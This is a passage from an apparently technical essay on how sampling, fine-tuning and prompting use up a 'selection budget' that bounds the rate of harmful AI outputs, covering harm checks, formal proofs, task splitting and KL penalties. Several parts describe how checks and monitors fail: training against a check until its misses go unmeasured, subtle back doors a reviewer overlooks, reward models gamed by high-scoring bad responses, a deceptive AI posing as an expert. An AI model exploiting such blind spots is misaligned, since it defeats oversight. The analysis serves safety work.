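A harm check examines each output and discards the ones it flags. Let its miss rate m be the share of the base model's harmful outputs that it lets through. Only these outputs can reach the user, and their total base probability is mh. Selection with amplification factor A can raise this to at most A·m·h, which is within the tolerated rate H as long as A is at most H/(mh). In bits, the budget becomes

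log2(H/(mh)) = log2(H/h) + log2(1/m).

A check that misses 1 in 100 harmful outputs adds 6.64 bits to the budget. For the four-function program, this raises the budget from 6.64 bits to 13.3, exactly what the task needs. The developer can keep the original model and draw programs until one is correct, which takes 10,000 draws on average. The chance of harm is then at most 10,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is the rate the developer will tolerate.

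This calculation assumes that the check never discards a correct, harmless program. Such false alarms waste bits, just as false rejects do, and a false alarm rate of 10% would put the program 0.15 bits over its budget. Even so, a strict check is often the better choice. A check that misses 1 harmful program in 1,000 but discards half of the good ones gains 10 bits and wastes one, for a net gain of 9. It beats the check that misses 1 in 100 and raises no false alarms, although the developer has to draw twice as many programs.

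A perfect success verifier can't replace the harm check, because a program with a back door may still get all four functions right.

Developers have to measure the miss rate on the harmful outputs that the base model actually produces, in the same proportions, rather than on a collection of known harmful examples. Suppose that 90% of the base model's harmful programs contain an obvious flaw, which the check misses one time in 1,000, and the other 10% contain a subtle one, which it misses half the time. The true miss rate is about 5%, so the check is worth 4.3 bits. If the collection contains only obvious flaws, the developer will measure a miss rate of 0.1% and credit the check with 10 bits. Relying on even 6.64 of those bits would raise the bound on harm to five times the tolerated rate.

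Measuring on outputs that have already been selected is also a mistake, because the developer would be counting the effect of selection twice. Selection may well favour the harmful programs that the check misses, but the factor A already allows for the worst case of this.

Measuring a check's miss rate reliably is expensive. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs to test the check on about 300 harmful outputs and have it catch them all. If one draw in a million is harmful, collecting that many takes about 300 million draws, or $3 million at one cent each. Someone also has to identify the harmful outputs without relying on the check being tested. The result holds only for that base model, because a different model may produce different kinds of harmful output.

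Combining several weak checks is an easier way to get a low miss rate, provided that they miss different things. If two checks each miss 1 harmful output in 10 and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 1 in 100, which adds 6.64 bits. If both miss the same outputs, the gain stays at the 3.3 bits that one check provides. Success verifiers can be combined in the same way. Two independent test suites that each pass 5% of wrong programs together pass 0.25%, so with the better model 80% of the accepted programs are right, compared with 17% for one suite. If both suites fail to test the same unusual inputs, the figure stays at 17%.

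Shared mistakes are a problem for reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose work Aminian and colleagues cite, found that ensembles of reward models reduce the number of responses that score well without being good, but do not eliminate them. A developer should therefore measure the miss rate of the combined checks directly instead of multiplying the miss rates of the individual checks.

### Formal proof

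A proof checker comes closest to a verifier with no false accepts. To verify a program formally, someone first writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing these proofs is one of the best uses of language models. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, he argues, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

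Retrying proofs can save bits. Suppose a model finds a proof for a correct program on 10% of its attempts. With only one attempt per program, the developer has to discard 90% of the correct programs, which wastes 3.3 bits. With 22 independent attempts per program, the developer discards only about 10% of them, which wastes 0.15 bits. The extra attempts select among proofs and don't change the mix of programs the model writes.

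Retrying is safe here because an invalid proof fails every time. It would be less safe with an AI judge that gives a new verdict each time it reads the same program. A wrong program with a 1% chance of passing on each reading would have about a 20% chance of passing at least once in 22 readings.

Until recently, proofs about real software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. A news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, gives the details. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned them into specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would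 not crash under stated conditions. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and a separate program called Rocq checked them, so nobody had to read them all.

Along the way, Claude found bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. The faulty decoder would pass any test suite without such an input, but an attempt to prove it correct for all inputs up to that size would fail.

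Proof checkers can have bugs. Lean, a widely used proof language, has had some, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. But the part of Lean that checks proofs is small, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages. The same bug is unlikely to appear in two of them, so combining verifiers works well here. Mathematicians already depend on Lean's checker. When Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, the proof ran to roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read, and Lean's checker confirmed it.

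### Harms that the specification omits

Even a flawless proof shows only that a program meets its specification. A program proven never to crash may still send users' passwords to a stranger. If a share c of the base model's harmful programs violate the specification, the checker will reject those, but the remaining 1 - c can pass, so the proof adds at most log2(1/(1 - c)) bits to the budget. A specification that rules out 90% of harmful programs adds at most 3.3 bits. To close the gap for the four-function program, it would have to rule out 99% of them.

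РБК-Украина reports that the guarantees in Anthropic's project cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions stated in each proof, for programs that run as a single thread on RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux. The proofs don't rule out a library doing something harmful without crashing, or misbehaving only when several threads run at once.

Many people who work on verification now regard the specification as the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding bugs doesn't prove the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. The journalist Metz, in *Cyber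 Defence*, adds that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

AI can write specifications too. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that this can give developers a false sense of security. If the same model writes both the program and the specification, it may miss the same danger in both. Inc. Russia also quotes Will Wilson, the head of the software-testing company Antithesis, which spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further flaws in the verified code through its own tests.

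An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much a check depends on knowing what to look for. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave the Claude Mythos 5 model the source code of four software projects containing 21 known logic bugs, places where the code breaks a rule it should follow. In some trials they stated the rule, and in others the model had to infer it from the code. One method had the model write informal proofs that the code was correct, and another had it review the code as an agent. Each method got three attempts per bug.

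| Method | Bugs found when the model had to infer the rule | Bugs found when researchers stated the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |

These bugs aren't a fair sample of a base model's harmful outputs, because they are historical and the newer Claude models recalled many of the older ones without seeing the code. A later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the 21 by code review without the rules, but only five of the nine that no model had recognised from memory. If the bugs were a fair sample, code review would add about 1.1 bits to the budget without the rule and 4.4 bits with it, while informal proofs would add only 0.7 bits without the rule. But even the perfect score of 21 out of 21 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate as high as 13%, which would justify adding only 2.9 bits, less than half of what the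 four-function program needs.

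## The case for splitting the task

Even with a better model or a better harm check, a developer who searches for a whole program needs all four functions to come out right in the same draw. A developer who can test each function separately can select the functions one at a time and then join them. Supporters of this approach argue that small steps are easy to check and retry. The number of draws needed then grows with the sum of the steps' difficulties rather than their product.

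The original model has to write 10,000 programs on average (10 × 10 × 10 × 10) to get all four functions right at once. If it gets them right one at a time, it has to write 40 functions on average (10 + 10 + 10 + 10), which is as much code as 10 programs. At one cent per program, the cost falls from $100 to 10 cents.

If a sampled program succeeds with probability p, splitting the task into m equally difficult parts reduces the average work from 1/p programs to (1/p)^(1/m). Each part succeeds with probability p^(1/m), so it takes an average of (1/p)^(1/m) draws. Each draw is 1/m of a program, so the draws for all m parts add up to the work of (1/p)^(1/m) programs.

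| How the developer splits the program | Draws needed on average | Work, in whole programs |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 10,000 programs | 10,000 |
| Two halves | 200 halves | 100 |
| Four functions | 40 functions | 10 |
| Eight half-functions | 25 half-functions | 3.2 |

Splitting the task saves less work if some parts are much harder than others. Suppose the model gets one function right one time in 1,000 and each of the others 46% of the time. The whole program is still right one time in 10,000, but the developer now has to draw about 1,006 functions, nearly all of them attempts at the hard one. That is as much work as drawing about 250 whole programs.

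The developer also needs a separate test for each function. With only a test for the complete program, they could still easily draw ten versions of each function, but they would have to search through 10,000 possible combinations to find out which versions were right.

### Simon's watchmakers

The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave this argument its classic form in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). One of his examples is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly must try half of the 100^10 possibilities on average, or fifty billion billion. Suppose instead that the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting. The click works like a test for a single function, so the burglar can set the dials one by one, in about 50 tries per dial and 500 in all.

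Simon's better-known example is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on that watch when he is interrupted. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but an interruption destroys only the one he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

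Simon supposes that a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes only about 44 watches per million attempts, while Hora finishes nine out of ten assemblies, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. Tempus also loses about 20 times as much work per interruption, 100 parts compared with 5. But Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to complete. Multiplying 20,000 by 20 and dividing by 111 gives Simon's estimate that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long.

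The true figure is closer to 2,000. Simon counts five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, but most attempts succeed and use all ten parts. If i is the chance of an interruption per part, finishing an assembly of n parts takes an average of ((1 - i)^(-n) - 1)/i part additions, including those lost to interruptions. The formula also shows how much the advantage depends on the interruption rate.

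| Chance of an interruption per part | Additions per watch, Tempus | Additions per watch, Hora | Tempus's work relative to Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | about 2,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 times |

When interruptions are rare, Tempus is slightly faster because he doesn't have to join units. Splitting a task saves work when most attempts at the whole fail. Otherwise, splitting and joining can take more work than the retries avoided.

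### MAKER and the million-step puzzle

The most extreme test of splitting so far used MAKER, a system from Cognizant's AI lab and the University of Texas at Austin. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

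Language models asked to write out the whole solution fail long before that. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the reasoning models that Apple's researchers tested failed completely beyond about eight disks (255 moves). Cognizant argues that the problem is how developers structure the work, and that better structure can provide reliability that larger models alone cannot.

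MAKER uses a separate agent, meaning a fresh call to a language model, for every move. Each agent's prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy for choosing the next move. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The agent replies with its move and the resulting position, which go into the next agent's prompt. Because no agent reads the history of the game, the prompts do not get longer, even after a million moves.

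Splitting alone would not have been enough, so each move also needed its own selection. Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model, which made a mistake on 0.22% of moves in their preliminary tests. At that rate, the chance of making a million moves without a mistake is about 1 in 10^1003.

#### Voting on each move

MAKER selects by voting instead of using a verifier. It asks for the same move again and again until one answer has k more votes than any other. Let p be the chance that a single vote is right, and suppose, as the worst case, that all the wrong votes agree with one another. The right answer then wins with probability

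p^k / (p^k + (1 - p)^k).

To see why, we can pair each sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead with the same sequence with every vote reversed, which ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The reversed sequence has k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones, so it is ((1 - p)/p)^k times as likely. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it is also the ratio of the total chance of a wrong result to that of a right one.

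With an error rate of 0.22%, the formula gives the following.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of no mistakes in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 455 | about 1 in 10^1003 |
| 2 | about 1 in 206,000 | 0.6% |
| 3 | about 1 in 93 million | 98.9% |
| 4 | about 1 in 42 billion | 99.998% |

Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of a perfect run, so they chose k = 3.

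Raising k by one divides the chance of a wrong move by p/(1 - p), which is about 450 here. A task with 450 times as many steps has 450 times as many chances to go wrong, so adding one to k is enough to compensate. For N steps and a target success probability of S, the required lead is approximately

k = log(N / log(1/S)) / log(p/(1 - p)),

rounded up, with natural logarithms. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A task with a billion steps would need k = 4.

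The method also needs few votes per move. Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p - 1 on average, so a decision takes about k/(2p - 1) votes, or just over three in this case. The total number of votes grows in proportion to N·log(N), slightly faster than the number of steps.

If each agent had to make several moves, the cost would grow much faster, because a vote would count towards the right answer only if every move in it was right. Meyerson and colleagues show that giving each agent m moves multiplies the cost by about 1/p^(m-1) for the same k. With an error rate of 0.22%, agents that made 1,000 moves each would cost about 9 times as much as agents that made one move each, and agents that made 10,000 moves each would cost more than three billion times as much.

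#### Discarding suspicious answers

MAKER throws away some answers before counting the votes. In the full run, it rejected any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asked again. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a confused model tends to write long, circular replies. About 0.1% of short replies were wrong, compared with about 10% of those longer than roughly 700 tokens.

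Few replies were that long, so rejecting them hardly changed the average error rate. It helped mainly on moves where the model was unusually likely to repeat the same mistake. Accepting long replies and trying to repair badly formatted ones, instead of rejecting both, left more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. This filter is a crude verifier that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Rejecting a correct reply does little harm, because the system only has to redraw one move.

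#### The result

MAKER got all 1,048,575 moves right. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially. Move 10,241 took the most votes, 18. Some of the wrong answers came from mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one, but the right answer eventually won.

Meyerson and colleagues had projected that the run would cost about $3,500 with gpt-4.1-mini. A reasoning model, o3-mini, made slightly fewer mistakes (0.18%) but would have cost about $9,400. The cheapest option, at a projected $1,700, was gpt-oss-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, although it made a mistake on 3.6% of moves and needed k = 6. They chose gpt-4.1-mini because its online service was more reliable. A model that is wrong sixteen times as often as gpt-4.1-mini can therefore still be cheaper to use, provided that the steps are small and voting can correct its mistakes.

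### What MAKER needs in order to work

Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle for MAKER by defining one move as one step, and the prompt supplied a strategy that solves the whole puzzle if the agents follow it. Cognizant describes this as carrying out a known plan. The researchers acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long task reliably. In the four-function program, somebody also has to decide what each function should do before the model can write it.

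In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had agents choose the split. Some agents proposed ways to break a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this until the pieces were small enough to solve. With enough votes, it correctly multiplied every test pair of five-digit numbers and 95% of the six-digit pairs. This is encouraging, but there are well-known ways to split multiplication problems, unlike most large projects.

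The voting formula also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step. If the model is right only 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, requiring a larger lead makes the result worse. The right answer wins 40% of the time with k = 1, 23% with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² - 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the best strategy, made a separate call for each move and used the same kind of voting with k = 3. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with n = 11, in 16% with n = 12 and never with n = 13, which takes only 195 moves. The model was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and extra votes on those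 moves only confirmed the mistake.

The hardest step matters more than the number of steps. GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with n = 16 in 96% of runs but never with n = 15, although the smaller puzzle has fewer moves. Pushkin and Abbé did not use MAKER's filter for suspicious answers, but they doubt that it would catch mistakes a model makes confidently. They got better results by splitting less finely. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model worked out eight moves in a row from both the current position and the previous one, and the system then used those sequences to vote on the disputed move. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of the n = 13 puzzles.

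The four-function program avoids the problem if each function has a good test. The model gets a function right only one time in ten, so voting would fail if any single mistake were more common than the right answer. A good test can pick out a correct version however rare it is, though rarer ones take more draws. MAKER shows what splitting can do without a verifier, but only on steps the model already usually gets right.

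### Splitting tasks on a phone

Few practical tasks come with a known list of steps. Researchers can test whether splitting still helps by removing it from a working agent system and keeping the rest. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) did this with mobile-use, a system that operates Android phones. Mobile-use divides each request into an ordered list of subgoals and shares the work between five agents, which plan, track the subgoals, read the screen, decide what to do and carry it out. They tested it on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real phone apps such as calendars and maps, where a program checks the phone's state to see whether the task succeeded.

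On 90 of these tasks, with two runs each, the full system succeeded 79.4% of the time. A version that kept almost all the other mechanisms but had one agent do all the work succeeded 53.3% of the time, a difference of 26.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 16.7 to 35.6). Removing any other single component, such as the final check that the goal had been met, made no significant difference.

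This is good evidence that splitting helped on these tasks, but it doesn't show why. The change removed both the list of subgoals and the division of work between agents, so either could account for the gain. Unlike in MAKER, splitting didn't make a small model sufficient. When Favreau and colleagues gave the deciding agent a cheap model with 8 billion parameters, success fell to 10%.

The gain disappeared on short tasks, where a single agent does well enough. On a second benchmark of brief interactions with simple web pages, the version without splitting succeeded 78.2% of the time and the full system 70.2%. That difference could be due to chance, but the full system also cost more, at $0.63 per task compared with $0.38.

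The benefit was smaller in another test. In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 104 everyday tasks, such as researching a topic and producing a report, and had an AI judge score the results from 0 to 1. Splitting the tasks raised the average score from 0.771 to 0.804, and so did adding a final check with repairs. Doing both raised it to 0.821, less than the two separate gains would suggest, and increased the average time per task from 28 to 54 minutes. If splitting and checking partly prevent the same failures, a developer who already has a good final check will gain less from splitting.

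### Fewer samples, but what about harm?

Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting also makes AI safer. An agent that handles one small step needs little information and few permissions, so developers can restrict and audit it more easily. Separate agents would find it harder to cooperate on something harmful, and small models may be less dangerous than large ones. These are reasons to expect agents to produce fewer harmful outputs or developers to catch more of them, but they don't establish how much selection a split task uses.

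In the four-function program, the developer draws versions of each function until one passes, which makes any version at most ten times as likely as before. That is well below the factor of 100 that the budget allows. But the developer selects four times, and the finished program contains all four results. Splitting the task has cut the work from generating 10,000 programs to the equivalent of generating 10, but it may not have saved any of the safety budget.

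## Does selection done in training or in the prompt count against the budget?

A developer who draws many programs and keeps the best one can count the draws, but other selection is harder to see. Much of the training that improves models consists of drawing outputs, scoring them and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more common. Asking for an expert's work in the prompt also makes some outputs more common than others. If these count as selection, a developer who starts from a better model may have used up much of the budget before drawing any programs.

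### Training as hidden selection

The sceptical case is clearest for a model that learns to imitate its own best outputs, a process called distillation. The original model writes a correct four-function program one time in 10,000, so best-of-100 with a perfect test returns a correct program about 1% of the time. Suppose the developer runs best-of-100 on many such tasks and trains the model on the selected outputs until a single draw is as good as the best of 100 was before. The tuned model is right one time in 100, like the better model in the earlier examples.

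But training may also have made harmful programs 100 times as common, raising their rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. If the developer still assumes the old rate and draws until a program is correct, they will calculate a harm bound of 1 in 10,000, when the true bound is 1 in 100. They think they have used 6.64 bits of selection but have used 13.3, as many as the task needed before training.

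Developers train models this way. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) fine-tuned a language model to imitate best-of-n in a single draw. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method from Google DeepMind, which Google used to train its public Gemma 1.1 models. A developer who downloads one of these as a base model starts with outputs that already reflect selection.

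Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Developers often add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from a reference model. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, restates a known result about where such training ends up if it works perfectly. For rewards r between 0 and 1 and a penalty of weight β, the best model gives each output the probability

base(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

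where Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the base model's outputs. Z is at least 1, so no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely, which is 1.44/β bits. A penalty weight of 0.217 therefore caps the amplification factor at 100.

If the reward is 1 for a correct program and 0 for any other, Z is also at least p × e^(1/β), so the factor cannot exceed 1/p. As the penalty shrinks, the probability of each correct program approaches 1/p times its original value, and the probability of every other program approaches 0. Drawing from the original model until a program is correct gives this same limiting distribution. The user therefore gets the same programs with the same probabilities, including the harmful ones, whether the developer selects during training or afterwards.

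### When the count can restart

The harm bound depends on a model's current harm rate, not on its history. If the developer measures the tuned model and finds that it still writes a harmful program only once in a million draws, they can use the full 6.64 bits again.

The sceptic's figure of 1 in 10,000 for the tuned model was a worst case, and the true rate may not have risen at all. (How much tuning changes harm in practice, and how many samples it takes to find out, is a separate question.)

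Measurement can also reveal harm that counting bits would miss. Best-of-100 can make an output at most 100 times as likely, but a model trained to imitate it may exceed that limit, because training also changes the probability of outputs that were never drawn. Gui and colleagues found that training only on the winners barely improved the model, so they also trained it on the worst draws. They also found that the tuned models' responses differed greatly in length, which the estimated KL divergence did not reflect.

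But a measurement covers only harms that a reviewer can recognise in an output and that appear on the tested inputs. A reviewer may recognise a crude back door but miss a subtle one. For the original model, a developer might have reason to think that even unrecognised harms are rare, for example because the model learned from people who seldom cause them. Selecting from that model's outputs keeps a guarantee for those harms too. After training, the developer can rely on where the outputs came from only by multiplying the original rate of harm by the amplification factor.

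The problem is worse if the check used for measurement was also part of the training reward. Suppose the check misses 1 in 100 of the original model's harmful programs, and these missed programs are 1 in 100 million of all the programs it writes. The developer trains the model until it writes only correct programs that pass the check, which makes those programs about 10,000 times as likely. Training removes the harmful programs that the check catches, but the ones it misses may now make up 1 in 10,000 of the model's programs. The same check finds no harm in any sample from the trained model, so the developer measures a rate of zero. If the developer then uses best-of-100, the bound on harm rises to 1%.

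A careful developer therefore needs two counts of selection. The first covers harms they can recognise and restarts at the tuned model's measured rate, while the second covers all other harms and continues from the original model. If training used an amplification factor of 16, and both kinds of harm started at one in a million, the first count still allows best-of-100 but the second allows only best-of-6, so the developer has to stay within best-of-6.

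If another company trained the better model from scratch, rather than tuning the original, comparing its probabilities with the original's gives no useful cap on its harm rate. The developer then has to establish that rate independently.

### Adding up the stages

To continue the count from the original model, the developer needs to combine the stages. For any output y,

final(y)/original(y) = tuned(y)/original(y) × final(y)/tuned(y).

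If the first ratio on the right is never above A₁ and the second never above A₂, their product is never above A₁ × A₂. Because amplification factors multiply, the total number of bits is at most the sum of the bits from each stage.

The true total can be lower than the sum of the two caps. Suppose 1 in 16 of the original outputs pass a test and training makes every output pass, which uses 4 bits. Best-of-16 with the same test then changes nothing, because all 16 draws pass and the developer picks one at random. The total is still 4 bits, although the caps add up to 8.

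KL divergences from successive rounds of selection don't add. Suppose a model goes through two rounds of best-of-4 and learns to imitate the winners perfectly after each. If the original model's outputs are ranked by score from 0 to 1, the best of four draws falls below rank u with probability u^4. After the first round, a single draw from the trained model has that same probability, so the best of four draws from it falls below u with probability (u^4)^4, or u^16. Two rounds of best-of-4 are therefore the same as one round of best-of-16. Sessa and colleagues give the general rule that M rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^M.

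Two rounds of best-of-4 have a combined amplification factor of 4 × 4 = 16, or 4 bits, the same as one round of best-of-16. But the formula log(n) - (n-1)/n gives a KL divergence of 0.64 nats for each round of best-of-4, or 1.27 in total, compared with 1.84 nats for best-of-16.

The missing 0.56 nats come from averaging the first round's log ratio over different outputs. The first round's KL divergence averages it over the outputs of the model that round produced, which gives 0.64 nats. The total uses the average over the final model's outputs, which is higher, at 1.20 nats, because the second round favours the same outputs as the first.

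| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent to | Bits | Sum of each round's KL (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) | Bound on harm if h started at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 4 | 1.27 | 1.84 | 1 in 62,500 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 6 | 1.91 | 3.17 | about 1 in 15,600 |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 8 | 2.55 | 4.55 | about 1 in 3,900 |

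The fourth round takes the program over its budget of 6.64 bits, but it looks the same as the first round if you measure only from the latest model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead assumes that the square root of the KL divergence adds across rounds of training, because the divergence in its reinforcement learning runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. For two rounds of best-of-4, this rule gives 2.55 nats, which is too high. The paper also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a developer can't convert a trained model's KL divergence into an equivalent number of draws.

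### Moving the reference model

Some methods update the reference model during training. In the repeated version of BOND, the model learns to imitate the best of two or four draws from an "anchor", which starts as the original model and is periodically replaced by the current one. The BOND paper presents it as an advantage that nobody has to choose the total n in advance. For a selection budget this is a drawback, because ten rounds of best-of-two amount to best-of-1,024.

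Sessa and colleagues tested this on summarising news articles. With a fixed anchor, the reward soon stopped rising, but with a moving one it continued to rise. The moving anchor let training take the model further from the original, but both versions got essentially the same reward at a given KL divergence from the original model.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, used resets for a different reason, to keep training from stalling. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions, with a small KL penalty. As the model moved away from its reference, the penalty came to dominate the training signal and progress slowed. When they extended the first run, the model's score on a set of competitive programming problems fell sharply. So they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model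 and restarted the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights. Training then recovered, and they repeated this over a series of eight runs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the same technique in a method called ProRL, and notes that training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps.

Each reset returns the reported KL divergence to zero without changing the model. A developer who reads only the latest figure would miss the divergence that built up before the last reset. The NVIDIA team used the penalty to keep training stable and didn't claim that it limits harm. Its weight was 0.0001, for which the formula above would allow a factor of e^10,000, though the formula doesn't apply exactly because their method rescales rewards. *DAPO* (2025), another training method for reasoning models, has no KL penalty, on the grounds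 that such models move far from their starting point anyway.

Developers can also restart each round of training from the original model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares this with other ways to start a round of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences supply the reward. Restarting discards the training from earlier rounds, but continuing from the latest model risks keeping bad behaviour that later rounds cannot undo. With a restart, only the last round's change to the model counts against the budget, although that round's reward model may still reflect what earlier rounds produced.

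A developer who keeps a copy of the original language model can also restore a cap after training. For each output, the developer divides the probability the tuned model assigns to it by the probability the original assigns, and discards the output if the ratio is above some limit K. If a fraction s of the tuned model's outputs pass this filter, the amplification factor is at most K/s. With K = 50 and half of the outputs passing, the cap is 100. That isn't enough for the four-function program, because with a cap of 100 at most 1% of the final programs can be correct, however good the training was.

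### Selection in the prompt

A prompt can also apply selection. In the post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers a model trained on human text as the base distribution for a quantilizer. The simplest prompt tells the model it is a good person who wants to accomplish a task. Changing this to "a good and extremely capable person" should produce better work, but Jermyn argues that it also raises the odds of a bad outcome. For example, the model might write as a biologist who invents something very useful that also makes engineered pandemics easier.

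He thinks drawing many outputs adds to the danger, because the best of them might be the work of a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or of a deceptive AI posing as one. He concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful, and that it needs so many draws for a few bits of selection that a bigger model is probably the better choice.

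This effect is limited if the model follows the prompt ideally. Suppose a fraction c of the authors in the training text fit the description. By Bayes' rule, asking for such an author multiplies the probability of each output by the chance that its author fits the description, divided by c. That chance is at most 1, so the amplification factor is at most 1/c, as for a quantilizer with q = c. Asking for the work of a one-in-a-hundred programmer could therefore use 6.64 bits, the whole budget, before the developer draws a second program.

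Real models only approximate this, and every useful request involves some prompt. So it makes more sense to treat the model and its prompt together as the base model and measure their harm rate, subject to the same limits on what can be measured.

Whether a task fits its budget depends on the ratio of harmful to successful outputs. If asking for an expert makes correct programs ten times as common and harmful ones three times as common, that ratio falls. Jermyn's argument therefore doesn't show that prompting for capability makes a task less likely to fit its budget. He gives no rates for either kind of program, and the word "good" in his prompt may make harmful ones less common.

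One commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that aren't built on human behaviour, and that an unsafe base distribution is a bigger worry than the statistical trade-off. Another suggested asking only for the work of a "pretty good" biologist while training the model on its own outputs, so that the standard of "pretty good" work slowly rises. Jermyn found this only slightly reassuring, since a gradual path could still lead from an ordinary human to a dangerous model. The prompt would stay the same, but if each training cycle favoured better outputs, each would use more bits of selection.

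Developers also try several prompts and keep the one that works best. If the average harm rate of m prompts is h, the rate for any one of them is at most mh, so choosing among them can use up to log2(m) extra bits. Choosing among 16 prompts uses up to 4 bits, which leaves the developer of the four-function program with best-of-6 instead of best-of-100.

Measuring the chosen prompt's harm rate can recover those bits for recognisable harms, but only if the measurement uses new draws. Suppose all 16 prompts are too harmful and each has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. There is a 56% chance that at least one passes, and a developer who reuses that result will think they have found a safe prompt.

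### How many samples one trained sample is worth

Bhatnagar, a researcher at Bosch in India, measured how many samples from a base model it takes to match a trained one. He compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, with a public version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. Their reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether an image has the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. The "exchange rate" is the smallest N at which the best of N images from the base model is as accurate as one image from the trained model.

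He used 398 new prompts in GenEval's style, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". An image counted as correct only if a vision-language model and an object detector both judged it correct. A single image from the base model was correct for 41.2% of prompts, and a single image from the trained model for 68.0%. A perfect picker, with access to both verdicts, needed 7.5 base-model images per prompt to match the trained model (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0), which is about 2.9 bits of selection.

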